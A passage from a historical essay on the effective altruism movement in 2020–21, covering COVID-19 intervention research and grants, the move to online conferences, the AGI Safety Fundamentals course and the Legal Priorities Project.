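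Countries had introduced measures at different times and in different orders, and the study used those differences to separate the effects. For the average pair of measures, the data held 504 days, added up across countries, on which one was in force without the other. Two researchers independently looked up the dates for each country and then resolved any conflicts. The model worked backwards from confirmed cases and deaths to the number of new infections each day, and from that to the reproduction number, *R*, the average number of people each infected person infects. It then compared *R* with the measures in force. The estimated effects were:

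| Measure | Reduction in *R* | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gatherings limited to 1,000 people | 23% | 0% to 40% |
| Gatherings limited to 100 people | 34% | 12% to 52% |
| Gatherings limited to 10 people | 42% | 17% to 60% |
| Some high-risk businesses closed | 18% | −8% to 40% |
| Most non-essential businesses closed | 27% | −3% to 49% |
| Schools and universities both closed | 38% | 16% to 54% |
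| Stay-at-home order, added to all the others | 13% | −5% to 31% |

The model assumes that each measure multiplies *R* by a certain factor. With no measures, *R* averaged 3.3. Closing schools and universities multiplies this by 0.62, limiting gatherings to 10 people by 0.58, and closing high-risk businesses such as bars and gyms by 0.82. Together they bring *R* to 0.97, just below the level of 1 at which an epidemic starts to shrink. Closing most other non-essential businesses lowers it further to about 0.87, and then adding a stay-at-home order lowers it to about 0.75. Some countries could therefore probably have stopped the growth of the first wave without ordering people to stay at home, though 0.97 leaves almost no margin for error.

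Brauner and colleagues repeated the analysis under 206 variations in the data and assumptions. Closing schools and universities cut *R* by more than 35% in 96% of them, and stay-at-home orders cut it by less than 17.5% in 96%. But these checks cannot rule out every other cause. People may have become more careful because they took school closures as a sign of serious danger, and the model would count the effect of that caution as an effect of the closures. Because most countries closed schools and universities at almost the same time, the study could not separate their effects. Its results also cannot be used to predict what happens when schools reopen with smaller classes.

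Kulveit reports that civil servants in several governments used the paper and that it became one of the ten most discussed in the journal's history. Many of the same researchers later studied Europe's second wave in *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19* (Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021).

### What held the team back

The published paper left out the comparison of each measure's benefit with its cost, which Kulveit considered the main purpose of the research. Kulveit and Leech (2022) explain in *How we failed* that an early version included an online survey in which people weighed up restrictions, such as two weeks without bars against two months of compulsory masks. Reviewers objected to so many aspects of this that the team removed it. Kulveit and Leech admit that the cost analysis, which took less than three weeks, had weaknesses,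 but say the reviewers opposed the whole approach.

Reviewers also rejected forecasters' numbers as unrigorous. When a reader asked how the team knew that the forecasters had improved its models, it replied that some of the forecasters' estimates had later proved much closer to antibody survey results than many published figures. The team also noted that the same reviewers accepted simple averages of past studies. This complaint is reasonable, though a reviewer can check an average more easily than a forecaster's judgement.

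Funding was the other obstacle. By June 2020 the team had estimates of how well restrictions worked and how winter would affect transmission, as well as forecasters who could predict when governments would act. It wanted to combine these in a public model to warn Western countries of new waves about three months ahead. A large funder from outside effective altruism offered $100,000, but Oxford University could not accept it in a way that let the team hire superforecasters in time. The team then tried to route the money through a charity, but the funder could not pay a charity it had not vetted, and vetting would have cost too much for so small a grant.

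No effective altruist funder provided the money. Kulveit, who declares a conflict of interest, thinks that between $100,000 and $500,000 would have made the project significantly more useful, and that the project had arguably done more good than any COVID-19 project Open Philanthropy supported. Open Philanthropy did give the company Good Judgment $75,500 for COVID-19 forecasting. It is unknown whether the missing model would have changed any government's decisions, but the money Kulveit thinks the project needed was a small fraction of what the movement had already committed to biosecurity.

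Kulveit estimates that his work and his collaborators', including the Czech advice, accounted for between a "large portion" and a "majority" of effective altruists' impact on the crisis in its first 18 months. He is assessing his own work, and confidentiality agreements prevent him from publishing some of the evidence. An admirer on LessWrong thought EpidemicForecasting had been well worth trying but had not achieved a major change, such as preventing 10,000 deaths. Both could be right if the movement as a whole had only a modest impact.

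### Donations, challenge trials and microCOVID

In early April 2020, about 20 friends started a group chat on how to spend their own money against the pandemic. They called themselves FRAPPE, short for the "Funding Rational Actors Promptly" Pandemic Endowment. Olsson and Moss (2020) reported that by late June the group had given at least $398,000 and influenced another $16 million, mostly through the decisions of one large foundation. The $16 million figure does not measure how much more good that money did because of the group's influence.

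Effective altruists usually judge a cause by its scale, how neglected it is and how easily more money could help. FRAPPE added speed, because infections were growing exponentially and few funders could act within weeks. Its largest listed gift, over $193,000, went to Fast Grants, which decided on applications for COVID-19 research within 48 hours. FRAPPE also gave $20,250 to Open Source Medical Supplies, whose volunteers had made more than 8 million items such as masks. It also recommended a Brazilian network that made face shields for health workers. Another recommendation, COVID-END, tried to stop researchers duplicating one another's work and had found 33 groups reviewing the evidence on masks in a single week.

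The group had at first wondered whether slowing the virus would save anyone in countries too poor to contain it, but Olsson and Moss explain why it would. Without a vaccine, infections start to fall once about 1 − 1/*R* of the population is immune, which is 67% if *R* is 3 but only 50% if masks and other cheap measures bring it down to 2. Slower spread also reduces the number infected after that point. The group cared a great deal about cost. Olsson and Moss cite an analysis of an earlier pandemic in which early contact tracing cost $2,260 per death prevented and closing schools cost $9.86 million. The ratio may have been very different for COVID-19, but a government that knew only how far school closures reduced *R* could not have compared the two measures on cost.

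Founders Pledge set up a COVID-19 fund with Silicon Valley Bank and, according to its *2020 research review*, continued to work with the Johns Hopkins centre and the Nuclear Threat Initiative throughout the pandemic.

Open Philanthropy spent much more. It recommended $2.53 million over three years for Stanford University to test an antiviral drug against COVID-19 and other viruses. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, lists grants of $1.78 million for antibody tests at Harvard, $1.3 million for antibody testing research at Berkeley, and $925,000 for diagnostic testing at the Broad Institute. It also lists $550,000 for the Center for Global Development to estimate the deaths and illness that disrupted health services and lost income would cause. Open Philanthropy also gave the Nuclear Threat Initiative $500,000 for its COVID-19 work.

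Another recipient, 1Day Sooner, campaigned for human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately expose volunteers to a controlled dose of a pathogen. These trials need fewer people and less time than ordinary vaccine trials. Open Philanthropy gave the group $500,000 in May 2020, and Good Ventures lists another $600,000 in November. The first COVID-19 challenge trial began in Britain in early 2021, too late to speed up the first vaccines, which were already in use. The group has since expanded its work to other infectious diseases and, according to Longterm Wiki, received a further $3 million over two years from Open Philanthropy in 2025.

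These pandemic grants total about $8.7 million. Open Philanthropy made over $200 million in grants that year, according to *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* (Karnofsky, 2021), so the pandemic grants were less than a twentieth of its giving. Its other main programmes continued.

Catherine Olsson of FRAPPE also led the development of microCOVID, an online calculator that estimated the risk of activities such as shopping or seeing a friend in units of a one-in-a-million chance of infection. *Customized COVID-19 risk analysis as a high value area*, an early EA Forum post about the tool, asked for help making it usable by effective altruists and shared houses.

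### Experts, amateurs and risky research

Effective altruists later argued over whether the experts they had funded gave good advice. In a lecture posted in late February 2020, Amesh Adalja of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said that no country could contain the virus and that buying masks would be excessive. Vietnam and New Zealand soon contained it. A FRAPPE member who looked into the centre found that its experts had advised against home-made masks in early March but had changed their position by the end of the month.

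The Global Health Security Index, which the centre and the Nuclear Threat Initiative produced in 2019 with Open Philanthropy's support, had rated the US and UK the best-prepared countries in the world. Its ratings were a poor guide to how well countries coped.

The centre's defenders said that one expert did not speak for the whole organisation. A former Open Philanthropy employee, who admitted to some bias, recalled that the centre's director, Tom Inglesby, was calling for an all-out effort to make protective equipment in January 2020. Another defender argued that the centre should be judged against other organisations that influence policy. That is the right test for a donor, but participants offered mostly recollections and single examples. Doing better than the CDC on masks would also be a low bar. The centre had the standing to correct official advice on them, but at first repeated it.

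Kulveit and Leech say that rationalists won the argument on masks but failed to change US policy, even though Open Philanthropy was a major funder of a centre with ties to top health officials. They give more credit to Petr Ludwig, a Czech writer from outside the community, whose campaign for home-made masks probably led Western countries to start using them weeks earlier. They also criticise effective altruists and rationalists for staying too cautious in 2021, even outdoors and after vaccination, and for dismissing sound research summaries because they came from government agencies.

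Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute with a background in medicine, was harsher in an 80,000 Hours interview in April 2020. He said that many effective altruists had been "comfortably ahead of the curve" compared with most non-experts, but that much of their discussion was a "miasma of obnoxious stupidity". He said people were rediscovering textbook epidemiology and lecturing the UK government on points its scientific advisers had considered weeks earlier. If they turned out to be right, he thought it would often be by luck.

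Lewis's own example shows how hard it is to judge who was right. He warned that cloth masks might increase the risk of infection, two weeks after the CDC had recommended face coverings. One trial supported him, since health workers with cloth masks did worse than a control group, but many in the control group had worn medical masks. Years later, he said that rereading the interview would probably remind him of some of his own mistakes. He thought it unclear who had done better overall, since some rationalists had also put copper tape on surfaces and sterilised their groceries.

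David Manheim, a biosecurity researcher and superforecaster in the movement, published a list of his own errors during the pandemic. He had spent years arguing for better pandemic forecasting, yet on most platforms he made no forecasts about COVID-19 until at least mid-March.

One forum user warned against comparing the experts' worst statements with the amateurs' best guesses. A fair comparison would cover the full range of views in both groups and allow for the constraints on experts who advise the public. The warning applies to Kulveit and Leech's claim about masks. Their evidence that the community was early included a link to a forum question, but a reader pointed out that the question had attracted hardly any replies. They answered that the link only showed the date and that most of the discussion had been private, which may be true but which outsiders cannot check.

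Another critique, *Why did EA organizations fail at fighting to prevent the COVID-19 pandemic?*, criticises effective altruist organisations for doing nothing when the US lifted a moratorium in 2017 on funding research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch had warned in 2014 that a laboratory accident could start a pandemic. Using the low end of one of Lipsitch's ranges and assuming 20 full-time researchers, the post estimates the risk at 1% a year.

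Readers replied that many effective altruists had worked on the problem, and that Lipsitch's figures were illustrative and covered a narrower kind of research than the Wuhan laboratory's. The post treats a laboratory leak as the likely cause of COVID-19, but the cause remains disputed. In his 2024 talk, Ord said credible investigations were about evenly split. Preventing such research in China would have taken much more than a public statement about US policy. But if the 1% figure is even roughly right, the movement had reason to campaign harder in 2017, whatever caused this pandemic.

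### Emergency teams and Ord's lessons

Kulveit and Leech concluded that some of the best chances to influence the future come in the middle of a crisis and last only weeks. In *Case for emergency response teams* (2022), they proposed recruiting 30 to 50 people who would train together every year and could drop their normal work at two days' notice. By October 2022 the project, called ALERT, had seed funding and 50 candidates. Manifund's *ALERT*, a later appeal to revive the project, says previous projects sought a large budget and failed to get one. The forecasting group Sentinel took up a similar plan. Its *Sentinel funding memo* describes a team that watches for catastrophes and a reserve team that responds to them.

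Ord had written in *The Precipice* that a clear and present danger would unite humanity. In 2024 he said that COVID-19 had done so for a few months, before people divided along the usual national and political lines. If a future crisis follows the same pattern, the best time to seek cooperation will be its first few months. Ord had also thought very highly of the World Health Organization and the CDC, but they fell short of his expectations. One explanation he had heard was that their skills had faded over decades without a serious test.

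Vaccines were the great success of the response. Experts had expected them to take at least a couple of years, but several were ready within one. Ord thought this speed would matter in worse pandemics too, because other measures mainly hold a pandemic back until a vaccine arrives.

Biosecurity specialists had expected governments to panic, spend heavily and then lose interest, and they had planned to protect some of the money for later years. But the surge in spending never came. Ord called the UK's spending on defence against future pandemics disappointingly weak, and said the US had done even worse.

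## Online conferences, an AI safety course and the Legal Priorities Project

The pandemic also stopped effective altruists from meeting in person. CEA had planned a conference in San Francisco for March 2020 and appointed advisers to help it decide whether to go ahead. With less than a month's notice, it replaced the conference with an online event on 21 and 22 March. Local groups moved their meetings online too. Meanwhile, members of university groups were starting a course on AI safety and a research organisation for lawyers, both of which would outgrow the groups they came from.

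### The conferences

CEA runs EA Global mainly for people who already act on the movement's ideas. Local organisers run EAGx conferences, with CEA's support, for a broader audience from their own region. Attendees at both usually say that one-on-one meetings are the most valuable part. After each event, CEA therefore asks them roughly how many "new connections" they made, meaning new people in the movement they feel able to contact, for example to ask a favour. It also asks them to rate out of 10 how likely they are to recommend the event to a friend.

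In March, a live host introduced mostly pre-recorded talks for four hours a day, at times that suited the US and Europe. Anyone could watch, but only people who had registered for San Francisco could book one-on-one video meetings. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2020) reported mid-year that it had met about half its goals for the event. It found that 37% of attendees made five or more new connections, compared with 80% at the London conference in 2019.

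The organisers of EAGxVirtual, held on 13 and 14 June, had more time to prepare. They made one-on-one meetings the main activity, added speed meetings and group discussions, and spread the programme across all time zones. They planned to admit almost anyone who knew the basics of effective altruism, and attendees could pay as little as $5. People from over 60 countries attended and held 2,495 one-on-one meetings, about 3.6 per person and more than three times the organisers' goal.

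The average score rose from 7.8 in March to 8.4 in June, within the usual range of 8.2 to 8.5 for in-person EA Global conferences. Better planning probably helped, but the audience had also changed. Many June attendees were at their first effective altruism event, whereas those in March had expected to travel to San Francisco. New connections rose from 4.4 to 4.9 per person, still far below the 2019 average of 8.4.

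CEA also worked with university organisers on two introductory events, where 44 discussion groups met after the talks. In the autumn it held a Student Summit, where students could meet professionals from the movement. One student, who had thought that working on AI policy required a PhD in machine learning, learned there that a master's degree was probably enough. EAGxAsia-Pacific, held in November, grew out of plans for conferences in Singapore and Australia. It was the first of the online events to be scheduled around the region's time zones.

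| Event | Attendees | New connections per person | Likelihood to recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2019 events, in person | about 1,555 | 8.4 | 8.5 |
| EA Global: Virtual, March 2020 | 456 | 4.4 | 7.8 |
| EAGxVirtual, June 2020 | 1,389 | 4.9 | 8.4 |
| Two introductory events | 867 | – | 8.4 |
| Student Summit | 759 students, 193 professionals | 4.4 | 8.0 |
| EAGxAsia-Pacific, November 2020 | 526 | – | – |
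| All 2020 events, online | 4,252 | 4.6 | 8.2 |

The totals come from *CEA's 2020 Annual Review* (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2020). The March and June rows include only people who used the networking app, so they slightly understate attendance.

Going online nearly tripled attendance and almost halved the number of new connections per attendee. Multiplying the two gives about 13,100 new connections in 2019 and 19,600 in 2020, but the 2020 figure assumes that newcomers at the introductory events made as many connections as people at the conferences. CEA later put the 2020 total at 15,521, about a fifth more than in 2019.

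Even that gain may only reflect who answered the surveys. Enthusiastic attendees are more likely both to make connections and to fill in a survey. CEA thinks this inflates the results of online events more, because fewer attendees respond. At the Student Summit, 192 people answered the survey, about a fifth of those taking part. If the 2020 total is 16% too high, there was no gain over 2019.

The surveys also count connections without measuring what they lead to. A critic on the EA Forum later argued that adding inexperienced attendees could raise the number of connections while making it harder for experienced people to find anyone useful to talk to. CEA's events team largely agreed and said it was working on a measure of connections that cause something good.

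The case for online events is stronger on cost. CEA spent $560,000 on events in 2020, or about $132 per attendee and $36 per connection. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Global* (2020) page now lists the cost of its conferences as $500 to $2,000 per person. At 8.4 connections per person, that is $60 to $238 per connection. Online events would still compare well if the surveys had overstated their connections by half. But these figures don't measure how much each person gets from an event. Online attendees took part for about four hours on average, while an in-person conference lasts two or three days.

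The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) planned another online conference for March 2021, which its *Save the dates 2021 EA conferences* describes as a chance for current and former members to reconnect. That October CEA returned to London, with about 900 people attending in person and 630 online. In-person attendees made 10.2 new connections on average, and online attendees made 2.4. The comparison is a little unfair to online events, since the organisers had concentrated on the people in the room. CEA planned three large in-person conferences for 2022 but did not give up on the online format. According to a CEA report copied by Longterm Wiki, the 2025 online event EA Connect was the largest CEA had run up to then.

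### Local groups and fellowships

Local groups reached fewer people in 2020, but more people took their fellowships, which are courses with an application process and about eight weeks of reading and discussion. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA, 2020) counted 184 people who completed an introductory fellowship over the summer and expected about 430 more by the end of December, for a total of roughly 610, compared with an estimated 400 in 2019. The true increase may be larger, because CEA did not count fellowships in spring 2020.

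Over the same period, the number of people who came to at least one group event fell from about 14,500 to 12,300, which CEA blamed on the pandemic. The fall looks steeper per group, from about 82 people to 49, because the survey covered around 250 groups in 2020, up from 176 the year before. Some of the per-group fall probably reflects small groups that the earlier survey missed. At the universities CEA was focusing on, attendance rose from about 2,000 to 2,500.

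Stanford's group had 195 people in its introductory fellowships that year, including leaders of the groups at Berkeley and UCLA. Two years earlier, one of its main activities had been a discussion group on a single book. At Brown, a grant from CEA let the organiser run two kinds of fellowship and offer career calls. By the organiser's count, the group went from zero to 37 highly engaged members within a year.

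The groups' effect on what people did is harder to judge. CEA surveyed 145 members of groups it had funded in 2019 and judged that 86 had taken significant action based on a good understanding of effective altruism. It then estimated how much good each person's action would do and how much of that was due to the group. It rated the group's impact as weak in 64 cases, moderate in 19 and strong in three. One of the three was a technical researcher who had gone to more than 20 group events in a year and thought the events had made a career in the field more likely. If CEA's ratings are right, a few members account for much of the groups' impact, so attendance is a poor measure of a group's value.

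By the end of 2020, the Centre for Effective Altruism was testing its own online fellowships, according to its *CEA update, Q4 2020*. The format soon spread to AI safety.

### AGI Safety Fundamentals

In 2020 CEA helped Cambridge's effective altruism group find a full-time organiser, Dewi Erwan. The city had an AI safety discussion group, whose members read a paper and then met to talk about it. Newcomers often could not follow the discussion and did not come back, and experienced members had to keep explaining the same basic ideas.

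People who wanted to learn about AI safety had few alternatives. The usual advice was to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical research, or to ask a researcher for a call. Beginners could not easily tell which posts mattered, and the calls took up researchers' time and favoured people confident enough to ask.

In November 2020 Erwan discussed the problem with Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge, who offered to write a curriculum. The course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, started the following year. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across a wide range of intellectual work.) From January to March 2021, ten leaders of AI safety groups around the world tried out the course for seven weeks. Ngo led one cohort of five, and Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, led the other. The pilot tested the readings and trained the ten to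 lead later cohorts.

Erwan expected about 50 applications for the second round, in summer 2021, and received more than 250. He thought lockdowns might have made people more interested in online courses. The organisers accepted 168 participants and recruited 28 facilitators, then put people with similar knowledge into groups of about five. Each week participants did around two hours of reading and met for an hour and a half. After seven weeks they could spend another four weeks on a project of their own.

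Ngo's revised curriculum, published later in 2021, begins with why advanced AI might be dangerous and then turns to possible technical solutions. It covers how an AI system could end up with goals its makers did not intend, how people might train systems using human feedback, and how researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. It ends with a week on governance.

A pilot participant pointed out that the new version's required readings for the second week assumed that AGI would pursue large-scale goals, while the reading that questioned this had become optional. Before the pilot, this participant had thought such goals were logically necessary. Ngo agreed that the question was important and replaced one of the required readings. Corrections like this matter because a course that most newcomers take can spread its designers' assumptions as well as their knowledge.

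About 120 of the 168 participants, or 71%, attended at least three-quarters of the discussions. One of the organisers later said that large open online courses typically have a completion rate of around 20%. The comparison favours the course, because its organisers had selected people who were already interested, but it suggests that meeting the same few people every week helps participants keep going.

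The evidence that the course changed careers is much weaker. Participants said they had become 10% more likely, on average, to pursue a career in AI safety. The organisers asked how likely they had been before the course and how likely they were now in a single survey at the end, because applicants might have exaggerated their interest to get a place. But people who have just enjoyed a course may misremember how keen they were before it. Only 83 participants filled in the survey, and there was no comparison group. If the 10% means ten percentage points, and those who did not respond were unaffected, the course would have produced about eight extra careers in AI safety. That would be a very good result for a part-time course, but the estimate depends on people's predictions about themselves.

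Some people in the field had doubts about the course from the start, because they suspected that anyone serious enough to become a good researcher would find the material alone, as they had. The organisers replied that a curriculum would save even the best people time, and that the field would eventually need more people than the few who had taught themselves. The second reply is better, since relying on people to teach themselves had also excluded capable people who did not know where to begin.

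Others worried that the course would draw attention to AGI and lead more people to build it. The organisers answered that most applicants wanted to work on safety, and that after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 the course could add little to the attention AGI was already getting. But the worry also applies to the jobs participants take afterwards. BlueDot Impact's *About us* page lists Anthropic and Google DeepMind first among its alumni's employers, and both companies build some of the most advanced AI systems and also study how to make them safe.

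Erwan and his colleagues founded BlueDot Impact in 2022 to run the course. It added courses on AI governance and biosecurity, and more than 10,000 people have taken its courses. It has raised $71 million and awarded $12.6 million in grants to people changing careers or starting projects. It has 20 staff, plans to have 50 within a year, and has moved its headquarters to San Francisco.

### The Legal Priorities Project

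The Legal Priorities Project also began in a student group. Members of the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School had the idea in autumn 2018, started work in late 2019, and announced the organisation on the EA Forum on 30 August 2020. Christoph Winter, a legal scholar at ITAM in Mexico and at Harvard, led it. His co-founders were Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI, Eric Martínez of MIT and Jonas Schuett of Goethe University Frankfurt. By the launch, they had received two rounds of funding from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Ben Delo, held a seminar at Harvard and organised a summer research fellowship.

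The founders wanted to create a new field called legal priorities research. It involves working out which of the world's problems legal scholars could do most to solve, and then doing the legal research. In the podcast interview *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project* (Hear This Idea, 2021), Winter stressed that this did not mean looking for the biggest problems within the law. Even if a badly drafted rule of evidence were a serious legal problem, the project would study it only if fixing it did more good than working on, say, engineered pandemics.

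The founders focused on future generations because of their longtermism, although Winter said that someone with other values could set legal priorities too. They chose AI, synthetic biology, extreme climate change and the design of institutions as their first subjects. When a forum user asked about nuclear war, the project replied that it was considering the subject but other people might already be giving it more attention. *Legal Priorities Research*, the full agenda by Winter, Schuett and colleagues, was published in January 2021. It kept AI, synthetic biology and institutions, but replaced climate change with research on how to set priorities and do legal research well. It also discussed space governance and animal law as areas for later work. A chapter on extreme climate change followed in 2022.

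One early study surveyed legal academics on how well the law protects people living at different times. On average, they thought people living more than 100 years from now should receive roughly as much protection as people receive today. They estimated that the law currently gives those future people about a third of the protection it should. This gap was larger than for any other group in the survey, including animals and people in other countries.

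The academics were less consistent about what the law could do. They rated environmental law as a better way to protect future generations than law as a whole, which includes environmental law. Winter and Martínez suspected a known reasoning error, in which people judge a specific possibility more likely than the general one that contains it. The survey is better evidence of what legal academics value than of which laws would work.

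Winter also pointed out that legal protection does not always work in practice. Eighty-one constitutions mention future generations, but the average constitution lasts only 16 years. Nigeria and South Sudan wrote funds for future generations into their constitutions but never created them. He guessed that extending the rights of living people to those not yet born, as in Germany and Brazil, would work better. He also thought courts might be more useful than parliaments, because future people cannot vote and courts often protect groups that lack political power.

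Winter suggested that existing law might cover some of the risks. In some countries, a person who sets fire to an empty house can be punished for the danger to anyone who might have been inside. He thought that developing transformative AI without adequate precautions might count as a similar offence, even if nobody could say exactly whom it endangered. But a prosecutor would first have to convince a court that the AI system posed a serious risk, whereas the danger of fire is widely accepted.

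By 2022 the Legal Priorities Project had the equivalent of about six full-time staff and spent $1.1 million a year. Journals and book editors accepted seven of its papers that year, and 473 people applied for 35 places at its summer institute in Oxford. Most applicants knew little or nothing about longtermism. This made it hard to hire senior researchers, and the project filled only one of the three posts it advertised. Conversations with policymakers persuaded it to give more attention to AI in 2023 and to write more reports and blog posts that policymakers could use.

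The project later dropped its other subjects and became the Institute for Law & AI. The institute's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* explains that, after studying problems from pandemic preparedness to institutional design, the researchers concluded that AI was the most important legal challenge of the time. They had also found little rigorous legal work on it. Winter still leads the institute, and O'Keefe has left OpenAI to direct the institute's research.

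One of the institute's three teams advises on US law and policy, and another works on how the EU applies its AI Act to general-purpose models. The third studies longer-term ideas, including designing AI agents to obey the law and a plan called Chips for Peace, in which the US and its allies would regulate advanced AI and share its benefits with countries that accept safety rules. The institute says its work has "significantly shaped" how the EU applies its rules. Its former fellows now work at the EU AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute and leading AI companies.
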